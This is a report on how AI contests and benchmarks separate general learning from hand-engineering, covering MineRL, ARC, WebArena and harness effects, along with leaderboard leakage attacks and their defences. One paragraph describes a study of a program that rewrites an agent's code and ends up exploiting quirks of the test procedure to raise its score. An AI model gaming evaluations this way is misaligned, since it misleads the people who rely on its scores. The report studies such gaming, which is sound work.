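| Rank in the final | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.61 | 72.51 |
| 2 | 42.41 | 39.55 |
| 3 | 40.80 | 13.29 |
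| 4 | 23.81 | 12.79 |
| 5 | 17.90 | 5.16 |
| 6 | 15.19 | 2.49 |
| 7 | 14.73 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 8.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 7.87 | 0 |
| Average | 25.84 | 16.42 |

Only seven teams scored in the 2020 final, so the top-nine average of 16.42 includes two zeros. It also includes the winner's 72.51, which the organisers later threw out. Without that entry, the top-nine average is 8.36, about a third of the 2019 figure.

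The drop could mean that hand-picked actions had raised the 2019 scores and the disguise removed this advantage. Or the disguise may have made the task harder for agents that were learning as intended. The organisers also trained agents for four days instead of six, on different hardware, and they mention the pandemic as a reason teams submitted fewer entries.

One group entered both years with related methods. It scored 40.80 in 2019 as i4DS and 12.79 in 2020 as NoActionWasted, but the second entry was in a track where agents learned only from demonstrations, without practising in the game. Measuring how much the disguise itself lowered scores would require training the same agents with and without it.

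HelloWorld's score rose from 19.84 in the first round to 39.55 in the final, even though the disguise changed the codes and textures. Teams could revise their programs between rounds, so the new codes may still have had an effect, but HelloWorld's agent clearly didn't depend on the codes it had practised with.

### The disqualified winner

Guss and colleagues wrote that obfuscation "completely prevented teams from action shaping and feature engineering". A year later, Kanervisto and colleagues reported in a footnote that the original winner of the 2020 contest, which scored over 70, had lost its place for breaking the rules. This is presumably why Mao and colleagues describe their entry as the winner of both rounds, although it originally came second in the final.

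The footnote does not identify the rule that the team broke. The rule may have had nothing to do with actions or features, so the disqualification does not refute the claim about obfuscation. It does show that the safeguards as a whole were imperfect. The organisers themselves trained the agent that scored 72.51, using new codes and textures, but discovered the violation only after publishing the results.

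"Completely" is too strong even without the disqualification. Developers could no longer see directly which action crafted a table, and this made the most obvious kinds of hand-engineering impractical. But MajiManji's list of necessary actions came close to action shaping done with statistics. Guss and colleagues also write that the entries were not specific to the contest's environment, although nobody had tested them in another one.

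As well as using the disguise, the organisers read the teams' code in both rounds of the 2021 research track, asked for an explanation when they were unsure, and disqualified teams that had broken the rules.

### Separate tracks and starter code

The 2021 contest also had an intro track that allowed hand-engineering, where the best teams scored far higher than in the research track. Because teams could script their agents openly there, they had less reason to hide scripts in the research track. The organisers could also compare what each approach achieved on the same task.

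The main purpose of the intro track was to attract newcomers, and it seems to have worked. Submissions rose from 490 to 1,190, although fewer teams took part. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend that other contests add an easier track alongside the harder one. To keep people interested in the harder track, they suggest giving it larger prizes or closing the easier one first. They had closed their own intro track a few weeks before the first round of the research track.

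Separate tracks still need a clear boundary. In the 2021 NetHack contest, a hybrid agent won the prize meant for neural networks.

Organisers can also influence teams through the example agents they provide, since many contestants build on them. In the first BASALT contest, the only example was a behavioural-cloning agent, and Shah and colleagues found that all but about five teams modified or extended it. The three examples in Diamond's intro track all contained hand-specified actions, and two of them combined these with learning, as did X3's hybrid agent.

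Milani and colleagues recommend that future contests provide varied examples, so that teams can see what the organisers are looking for and start from working code. This might have spared KABasalt much of its software work in 2022. It would make learning from feedback easier to try, though teams could still add scripts.

### Prizes for following the intent

From the first year, the Diamond organisers gave research prizes to encourage teams to explore widely, even if it lowered their scores. In 2019 one prize went to the team mc_rl, which came second using only imitation, and another to a team that came ninth using only reinforcement learning. In 2021 the BASALT organisers gave a prize for creative research to NotYourRL.

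In their account of BASALT 2022, Milani and colleagues describe the tension between a contest's intent and its metric as one of the biggest questions for organisers. Organisers can set strict rules, as in Diamond, but then someone has to check that teams comply and keep explaining what the rules allow. The BASALT organisers instead allowed any method and paid extra for interesting research. Milani and colleagues think each contest can adjust the balance between the more objective score and this more subjective judgement.

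AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced $5,000 for these prizes. Teams could win one with a negative result, such as evidence that human corrections did not help, or with the best result for a particular approach. A formula for how much human data an agent needs would also have qualified.

Each of the contest's advisers chose one team to receive $1,000. They read a description of each team's method, watched a video of its agent, and could look at its score. UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each and KAIROS received one. The advisers tended to prefer elegant and ambitious methods, even ones with low scores. KAIROS had finished slightly below the baseline, and Milani and colleagues use it as their example of a team that chose to follow the contest's intent.

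Most of the prize money still depended on the score. GoUp received $7,000 for first place with an agent that relied heavily on scripts, while KAIROS received $1,000 for its research. The organisers had also offered $100,000 for matching human performance on at least three of the four tasks, by any method. A team that cared only about money therefore had good reason to hand-engineer if it expected to score higher that way.

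Nobody has tested whether research prizes change what teams do. KAIROS moved from hand-engineering to preference learning between 2021 and 2022, but BASALT had a creativity prize in both years, and the starting model and the contest's stated focus also changed. The advisers judged the ideas behind an agent, not how much it had learned about what people want. A research prize is good evidence that a method is interesting, but it doesn't change the leaderboard, where GoUp is still in first place.

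### What enforcement costs

Diamond's ban on domain knowledge led to many questions in 2019. Milani and colleagues report that teams asked these questions through several channels, often more than once, and that no single place had a full answer. The committee also spent more hours than it had expected reading code for hand-written behaviour. The limits on training time and practice were numerical, so they caused no such trouble.

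Other contests have had the same problem. The organisers of a robot-learning contest explained in AIcrowd's *Cropping images rule exception and other rules clarifications* that teams could not use computer vision to reward a robot for moving its gripper towards a cube. They let teams crop the camera image, but only to one rectangle with specified pixel coordinates. BASALT allowed almost everything, and Shah and colleagues received barely any questions about its rules.

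Retraining takes a lot of computing time. The 2019 final had 13 teams with up to five entries each, so the organisers had to be ready for as many as 65 six-day training runs, or 390 machine-days. They could not use faster machines without breaking their own limits, and the results came late. BASALT's organisers retrained only the top entries, but in 2021 they still finished only about a week before the workshop. They advised future organisers to allow three months for evaluation.

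Strict rules can also put people off. Some contestants thanked the Diamond organisers for the intro track because they had found it too hard to get started in earlier years. But BASALT, with its loose rules, was less popular than Diamond in 2021. It had about 300 registered participants and 271 submissions, while Diamond had about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions. Shah and colleagues suspect that BASALT's four separate tasks made it harder to submit an entry. Contestants also had no reward function to measure whether a change had helped, and the public leaderboard was too unreliable to use instead.

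Human judges are expensive too. In their proposal for the first BASALT contest, Shah and colleagues estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay judges only at the end. At that price, judging all 271 submissions would have cost about $27,000. The more detailed comparisons from the 2022 contest cost about $870 per player. Judges also see only behaviour, so the organisers had to inspect code as well.

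## Do held-out tasks separate general learning from task-specific engineering?

Held-out tasks only partly separate general learning from task-specific engineering. A script for one known task is useless on a task its developer never saw, but developers can still engineer for the whole family of tasks that the hidden ones come from. In 2020, for example, a search over hand-written operations won a contest made up entirely of hidden puzzles. Hidden tasks also become less useful each time organisers report a score on them, and most benchmarks have too few of them to tell a good agent from a mediocre one.

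### Two ways to buy skill

The main argument for hiding tasks comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of an ability to learn, because developers can raise that skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He doesn't object to this when the skill itself is the goal.

ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, was an early example of a program that relied on built-in knowledge. Its developer, T. G. Evans, knew what the puzzles looked like, worked out a general way to solve them, and coded the solution. In Chollet's view, the person who does this has solved the test, and the program only records the solution.

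Data can have the same effect. Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries, it could master any video game, although it would hardly generalise. UniTeam's BASALT agent worked in much the same way, searching recordings for the closest match. Chollet also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. Within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that reliably beat it.

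### New to the developer as well as the system

Machine-learning researchers usually test a system on examples that were not in its training data. Chollet calls success on such a test system-centric generalisation, and points out that this doesn't account for whatever the developer built in. The plate-carrying program from the first section has no training data, so every dinner table is new to it, and by this standard it generalises very well.

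Chollet's alternative is developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. This definition treats the developer as part of the system. The plate-carrying program fails this test when the job changes.

Chollet also gives a formula for intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. It measures information by the length of computer programs. Let $H(S)$ be the length of $S$, the shortest program that does a task well enough, and let $H(S \mid A)$ be the length of the shortest program that can produce $S$ when it has $A$ to work from. If $A$ is the system before training and $R$ is the shortest program that performs perfectly in the training situations, then

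$$\text{priors} = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A)}{H(S)}, \qquad \text{difficulty} = \frac{H(S \mid R, A)}{H(S)}$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Difficulty is the share that is still missing after combining the starting system with a program that merely fits the training. A third quantity, experience, adds up the useful new information that the system receives at each training step, again as a share of $H(S)$. Each task then contributes

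$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

averaged over the ways training might go, with failures counting as zero. The system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in question.

Suppose the shortest good program for clearing a table is 1,000 bits long. The plate-carrying program already contains it, so its priors are 1, its difficulty is 0, and it scores zero however well it clears the table. A learning robot starts with 100 useful bits and gets 500 from demonstrations, and 400 bits of the solution go beyond what the demonstrations required. It scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. A slower learner that needed 900 bits of experience to reach the same skill would score 0.4.

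Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for programs in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests, not a way to score them. It also helps explain what different rules achieve. MineRL Diamond's limit on practice reduced experience, and its ban on domain knowledge reduced priors. A held-out task instead raises the difficulty, without anyone having to read the code.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether this definition covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of it. The case for hiding tasks doesn't depend on settling this disagreement.

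### What a benchmark can hide

Organisers can hide a seed, a variation of a known task, a whole task, or a whole domain from developers. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) argues that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden material should differ from what developers can see. The paper sorts 17 agent benchmarks by how general an ability each seemed to test, and checks whether each hid the right kind of material.

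| What is hidden | Example for a table-clearing robot | Ability under test | Benchmarks that hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The same plates in new positions | One task under fixed conditions | 1 of 1 |
| Variation | Unfamiliar plates in another kitchen | One task under changing conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Task | Laying the table | Any task in one domain | 1 of 8 |
| Domain | Booking a flight | Tasks in many domains | 0 of 2 |

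Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to those whose designers only planned to add a hidden set. Seven had no hidden material and no stated plan to add any.

BASALT hid only the seeds that generated the test worlds. Developers had the four task descriptions from the start, so KAIROS could write a waterfall routine that worked on any mountain. Chollet had criticised this kind of test two years earlier, writing that new levels of a known game measure only whether a system can handle new samples of something its developer already understands.

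Hidden seeds are still useful for catching agents that memorise. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In most of the games, agents trained on 500 levels did much worse on new ones. Hand-written scripts don't memorise levels, so this test is harder for learning agents than for scripts.

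WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, has no held-out tasks, so developers can tailor an agent to the tasks it will be scored on. It has 812 tasks on copies of six sites, and in 2024 its top agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, over ten percentage points more than the runner-up. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had hard-coded procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, the agent added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This stops working if the site changes its addresses. Even small risks like this add up, since an agent that calls 30 procedures in a row, each 98% reliable, completes them all only about 55% of the time.

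Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing shortcuts, because closing them off once is easier than inspecting every agent. They don't blame STeP's developers, who had set out to combine fixed procedures for tasks they knew in advance. Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP's accuracy to fall sharply on unfamiliar websites, but did not test this.

### MAGICAL: changing one feature at a time

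Hidden variations of a task can show whether an agent that actually learned from people understood the purpose of their demonstrations. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a test a year before Shah helped launch BASALT. In its eight tasks, a simulated robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace, for example to arrange them in a line or group them by colour.

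For each task, the agent learns from ten human demonstrations that begin from the same arrangement. It then attempts versions that change one thing at a time, such as the blocks' positions, colours or shapes, but keep the same goal. Toyer and colleagues chose the demonstrations so that a person watching them could work out the goal well enough to succeed in every version. They also gave all versions of a task the same length, so that an early ending could not reveal the goal, as it had in the Hopper experiment.

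A score of 1 matches a perfect demonstrator, and doing nothing scores 0. These are the averages for two imitation methods:

| Method | As demonstrated | Blocks moved slightly | New layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial imitation | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Both methods learned a good deal about where to drive but little about the purpose of the task. In one task, the robot had to push out the one block whose colour did not match the surrounding region. The agent trained by behavioural cloning drove in much the same forward arc wherever it started. Testing only on the demonstrated arrangement would have missed this and made adversarial imitation look like a fairly good way to learn what people want.

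The usual remedies helped little. Training on all the tasks together lowered the cloned agent's score with new colours from 0.39 to 0.30, possibly because the agent used colour to tell which task it was doing. One of the more useful choices, having the camera follow the robot instead of showing the workspace from a fixed position, came from the researchers' knowledge of the problem. It raised adversarial imitation's score on new layouts from 0.03 to 0.22.

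MAGICAL is better at exposing shallow imitation than at exposing hand-engineering. Its tasks and variations are public, so a developer who reads that the robot should group blocks by colour could write a program that does so in any layout. That program might beat every agent in the table without using any demonstrations.

### The Procgen contest: hidden games

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that AIcrowd ran in 2020. Teams could develop their methods on the 16 public Procgen games, while the organisers kept four new games hidden. As in MineRL Diamond, teams submitted training code. The organisers ran it separately on each game, for eight million steps and at most two hours on one graphics processor. In the generalisation track, agents trained on 200 levels of a game and were then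 tested on 1,000 randomly chosen levels.

An agent could therefore practise on a hidden game before the test, using the game's own reward. The game was hidden only from the developers. This closely fits Chollet's requirement, and it makes a script for any single game nearly useless.

The winning team, TRI, averaged 0.608 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible result, compared with 0.200 for the organisers' example agent. All the methods Mohanty and colleagues describe are general learning algorithms with adjusted settings, and none contains a plan for a particular game. The second-placed team, MSRL, reached 0.529 with the same basic algorithm as the example agent, after tuning the settings and network size and adding a standard penalty on large network weights.

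Tuning can also fit a method to a family of games. TRI, for example, gave its agent a small penalty for doing nothing, which is sensible in fast arcade games but might be harmful elsewhere. The hidden games came from the same designers as the public ones, so testing on them could not show how well such choices would work in other kinds of games.

The final scores are also a weak measure of performance on the hidden games. These games counted for half of a team's score in the first two rounds, but in the final the organisers averaged all 20 games equally, so the four hidden ones counted for a fifth. TRI could have reached 0.608 by averaging 0.76 on the 16 public games and scoring zero on the hidden ones. That is very unlikely, but a separate average for the hidden games would have better measured what the contest was meant to test.

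Limiting the number of practice levels changed which methods ranked near the top. João Schapke came second in a parallel track with unlimited levels but eighth when the limit was 200, while MSRL rose from seventh to second.

### ARC in 2020: hidden puzzles and hand-written operations

Chollet built his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1), so that every test task would be new to developers. Each task is a puzzle on grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. It must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle.

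Solving these puzzles resembles learning intent from demonstrations, since the puzzle's author has a rule in mind and conveys it only through examples. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand to keep them varied. They require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He released 800 of the 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private.

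The contest platform Kaggle held the first ARC competition in 2020. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), no entry based on deep learning solved more than 1% of the hidden puzzles. The winner, an entrant called icecuber, solved 20% without any machine learning.

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that the top two programs both searched through combinations of operations that their developers had written by hand. An operation might cut out the largest object, mirror a grid or change a colour. For each puzzle, each program tried chains of operations until it found one that turned every example input into its output, then applied that chain to the test grid. The runner-up had 50 operations, which give 125,000 chains of three steps and 312.5 million chains of five, so this kind of search soon runs out of time on complicated rules.

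These programs fall somewhere between learning and hand-engineering. They used the examples to solve puzzles their developers had never seen, which a fixed script could not do. But all the ideas they could combine came from people who had studied 800 similar puzzles. Icecuber did not think the solution brought the field any closer to general AI.

Chollet had suggested a similar approach in his 2019 paper, where a solver could start from a hand-written language of basic concepts and search for programs in it. He hoped for a small set of abstract ideas that would work for any puzzle, whereas a contest rewards whatever collection of operations solves the most hidden puzzles.

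### ARC after 2020: from operations to data

Hand-written search stayed competitive for years. By 2024 its best result on the private puzzles had risen to 40%. The team MindsAI had the best score that year, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. The official winner, the ARChitects, scored 53.5%.

Both teams used test-time training, in which a language model trains briefly on the examples of each new puzzle before answering. This made a large difference, as no model that predicted the answer directly without it scored above 11%. A system that adjusts itself to each hidden task is learning in a stronger sense than one that picks from a list of operations.

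The developers also prepared these models with large numbers of practice puzzles. Chollet and colleagues mention a collection of 400,000 artificial ARC-like puzzles, and a program that produces endless new examples of the 400 public training puzzles. Chollet had wanted tasks for which nobody could generate unlimited practice material. Within five years, developers had switched from using built-in knowledge to using data to improve performance.

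ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025, keeps the format but has more complex puzzles. At least two members of the public solved each one without training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report these results:

| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with added control code | Repeated drafting and checking of answers | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose model | 31% |
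| NVARC, contest winner | Test-time training and artificial puzzles | 24% |
| The ARChitects, second place | Language model that refines its own answers | 17% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Network with 7 million parameters | 8% |
| CompressARC | Separate tiny network for each puzzle | 4% |

The contest entries ran under a tight computing limit. NVARC cost $0.20 per puzzle, while Gemini 3 Pro with the added code cost $31. These figures date from the end of 2025. At the time, Chollet and colleagues already thought that reaching the contest's accuracy target on these puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, and current models probably do much better.

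CompressARC is the closest of these systems to general learning as this report defines it, though its network design builds in some assumptions about grids. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialized network and trains only on that puzzle's examples. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, the same share of the private puzzles that icecuber's hand-written operations solved in 2020.

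A higher ARC score is therefore good evidence of progress on ARC puzzles and weaker evidence of anything broader. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods don't carry over reliably from one version of ARC to the next. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The newer puzzles are harder for every system, so the drop doesn't show how much of the ARC-AGI-1 score came from fitting the older puzzles.

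### Engineering for a family of tasks

A hidden task is new only where it differs from the public ones. Every ARC puzzle uses the same ten colours and the same kind of grid, and many share ideas such as symmetry, so a developer can prepare for these features without seeing the hidden puzzles. Chollet listed this as a weakness in 2019 and planned public contests partly to find out whether such shortcuts existed. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, which suggests that simple search was enough for about half of them.

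The same would have happened to some extent if BASALT had added a hidden fifth task. KAIROS could have reused its map, its learned navigation and its routine for getting out of water, but it would have lost its most important part, the state machine that encoded the team's understanding of what people wanted.

Developers can also exploit how a benchmark runs its tasks. *Bad Genius* (2026) studies a program that keeps rewriting an AI agent's control code to raise its benchmark score. The program can end up relying on a regularity in the test procedure that is unrelated to the ability being tested. If the hidden tasks use the same procedure, the shortcut works on them too, so a good score on them can be falsely reassuring.

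Generating tasks automatically makes them easier to produce, but it may create a new shortcut. If one program produces all the puzzles, a developer can work out how that program operates instead of how to solve the puzzles. Chollet suggests a generator that keeps learning and draws on the real world for new material. For games, he suggests changing the rules as well as the levels. An agent that trained on Dota 2 would have to learn a different game of the same type, and its score would depend on how much practice it needed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies part of this idea by counting the actions a system needs in games it has never seen.

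### How repeated scores leak a hidden set

If a contest hides the answers to its yes-or-no questions but tells entrants what percentage they got right, an entrant can change one answer, submit again, and learn the correct answer from whether the score goes up or down. Few people cheat this openly, but anyone who submits twenty versions and keeps the best is also fitting the entry to the hidden answers, though more slowly.

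Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack that needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each surviving list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers, 1,000 random lists would produce a final entry that scores about 61% on those questions and 50% on any others.

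Blum and Hardt show that this error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden answers. Kaggle limits the error by restricting how often people can submit and by reserving part of the hidden data for the final ranking. That protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard.

ARC entrants submit programs, so they can't change one answer at a time, but they can still use their score to see whether a new operation helped on the hidden puzzles. By late 2024, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, they made two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one for scores during a contest and one for the final ranking.

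### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution is to report less. Under their Ladder method, an entrant gets a new score only after beating their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. If $R_{t-1}$ is the lowest error rate reported so far, $\eta$ is the margin and $r_t$ is the new entry's measured error rate, then

$$R_t = \begin{cases} r_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } r_t < R_{t-1} - \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

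Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and an entrant's best error rate is 30%. A new entry with 29.6% gets the answer "30%", so the entrant can't tell whether it was slightly better, the same or much worse. An entry with 28.8% gets "29%". The random lists in the attack rarely beat the previous best by enough, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, this limit grows by about 26%, while the error from the attack on an ordinary leaderboard can grow tenfold.

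A second version sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new entry's results differ from the previous best's, question by question. If two ARC programs got different results on 10 of 100 puzzles, the new one would have to lead by more than about three puzzles to change the leaderboard. A real improvement of two puzzles would go unreported, which is frustrating for the entrant.

The Ladder made little difference on real data. Blum and Hardt applied the automatic version to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the ranking barely changed because entrants had not overfitted much. Limited overfitting seems to be common. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites an analysis of many contests that found little sign of serious overfitting from repeated testing. Leakage may matter more for a benchmark with 100 hidden tasks than for a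 contest with thousands of hidden examples, because each task is a larger share of the score.

The method also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one person controls. No leaderboard rule addresses engineering for a family of tasks, which a developer can do from the public examples alone.

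### How many hidden tasks are enough?

Suppose one agent can do 70% of the tasks in some domain and another can do 50%. A contest gives each agent $n$ hidden tasks and counts the successes. The difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46}{n}}$$

With ten tasks this is 0.21, slightly more than the true difference of 0.20, so the result would be close to meaningless. By the usual standard, researchers accept a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have a 90% chance of passing that test, the true difference must be about 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. This gives

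$$n = \frac{3.24^2 \times 0.46}{0.20^2} \approx 121$$

Detecting a smaller gap requires many more tasks. It takes about 23 tasks to tell 90% from 50%, but about 515 to tell 60% from 50%.

Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them. If the better agent succeeds at nearly everything the weaker one can do, most tasks give the same result for both and add no noise to the comparison. When the better agent alone solves 25% of the tasks and the weaker agent alone solves 5%, about 68 tasks are enough to detect the difference. Blum and Hardt recommend paired comparisons because competing entries often fail on the same examples.

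A contest with many entrants needs more tasks, because some of them will be lucky. Blum and Hardt quote a standard bound on the chance that any of $k$ measured success rates is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{chance of error} \leq 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

A contest needs 220 tasks for two agents, or 530 for a thousand, to give 95% confidence that every measured rate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate. These task counts are sufficient only if developers did not use earlier scores on the same tasks to choose their entries.

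Few agent benchmarks come near these numbers. If BASALT had tested agents on four hidden tasks and scored each one as a success or failure, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would have completed at least three of them 31% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 70% would have completed two or fewer 35% of the time. Procgen's 1,000 test levels per game gave a precise score for each of its four hidden games, but more levels would not show how the same method would do on a fifth game.

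ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in its final hidden set, almost exactly enough to distinguish a score of 70% from one of 50%. Smaller gaps are uncertain. NVARC beat the ARChitects by 7.5 percentage points in 2025, which is about 1.5 standard errors if the two systems' results on each puzzle were independent. Without a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison, we can't be confident from those totals that NVARC was the better system.

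## When a language model acts through a harness, whose skill is measured?

When a language model plays a game or uses a website, its score reflects both the model and its harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. The harness can matter as much as the model. On the same 25 puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% and 95% with three harnesses. Some of the help these harnesses gave was general, such as letting the model keep its earlier reasoning, which would be useful on almost any long task. Other harnesses contain a person's knowledge of one task, so part of the score reflects that person's skill.

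### One turn of a game

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. To play a game, it needs software, called a harness, that describes the current screen, turns the model's reply into a button press, and controls how much of the earlier game stays in the model's input. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness also provides tools, organises planning and allocates calls to the model.

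Suppose a model is playing Pokémon and its character is standing in a small cave. The barest harness sends a picture of the screen and asks for the next button. A developer could add a map:

```
######
#P.#E#
##...#
######
```

P is the player, E is the exit and # is a wall. The exit is three squares to the right, but a wall is in the way, so the player has to go right, down, right, right and up. With the map, the model doesn't have to recognise walls in a picture or remember where it has been.

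The developer could then add a hint to leave the cave and head north to the next gym, so the model no longer has to decide what to do. Finally, the developer might add a routine that finds the shortest path to any square and presses the buttons. A model that picks the right button 90% of the time gets five in a row right only 59% of the time, but with the routine it needs to make only one correct choice.

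The character can leave the cave with any of these harnesses, so the outcome doesn't show which parts the model solved. In a test of intent, the hint distorts the result most, because the test is meant to measure whether the model can work out what to do next.

The web agent STeP shows the same problem on a real leaderboard, WebArena. Kapoor and colleagues examined STeP's hard-coded procedures. Nobody can credit its lead to its language model without running the same model with those procedures removed.

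### Changing only the harness

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment of this type. It gave GPT-5 Mini six kinds of task, such as heating or cleaning an object, under three levels of harness. The model and the format of its tools stayed the same. These are the percentages of tasks it completed:

| Task | Low harness | Middle harness | High harness |
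|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 71.2 | 67.8 | 93.2 |
| Look | 16.1 | 12.9 | 77.4 |
| Clean | 19.0 | 20.7 | 36.2 |
| Heat | 12.8 | 20.5 | 66.7 |
| Cool | 15.2 | 34.8 | 78.3 |
| Pick 2 | 17.1 | 12.2 | 61.0 |
| All | 28.1 | 31.0 | 68.3 |

The high level more than doubled the overall score and raised the score for cooling tasks fivefold. But the middle level did worse than the low one on three of the six kinds of task, so adding to a harness doesn't always help. GPT-5 Mini's score on a benchmark that used only one of these harnesses could have been anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the harness.

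### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC contests, has faced this problem since it launched its third benchmark in March 2026. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* are played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. Depending on the game, an agent can use up to five action keys and an undo key, and can select a square. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

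This makes the benchmark a partial test of whether an agent follows human intent. The agent has to discover a goal that someone chose but did not explain. But it can tell it has succeeded when the game moves to the next level, and no person provides demonstrations or feedback. An agent could be very good at working out how to win such games and still misjudge what someone wants from a waterfall.

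The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs.

There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and another 55 for the annual contest. ARC Prize calls the games for commercial models semi-private because it has to send them to the companies' servers, where they might leak.

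### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's number of actions, the score for completing the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that doesn't complete the level gets zero. The limit of 1.15 restricts how much an agent can gain from a trick on one level.

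Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, its score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. An agent completes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1875) / 15, or about 11%. With perfect efficiency on those three levels, it would have scored at most 6/15, or 40%.

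Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for any length of time, or use a tool to simulate thousands of possible moves, without affecting its score.

### What the official leaderboard allows

ARC Prize wanted to exclude two types of preparation, one of which is building an agent with knowledge of the particular games it will face. To show how easy this is, it released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize therefore leaves scores on the public games off the official leaderboard.

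The other type is preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training a model on many imitations of them or by writing strategies for them into the harness. Hidden games alone can't prevent this, so the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It carried forward only the model's own replies as memory for later turns.

The technical report described this as testing without a harness, but ARC Prize now calls it the Standard harness. The new name is more accurate because some software still has to describe the grid to the model and control what the model can remember.

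### One harness on unfamiliar games

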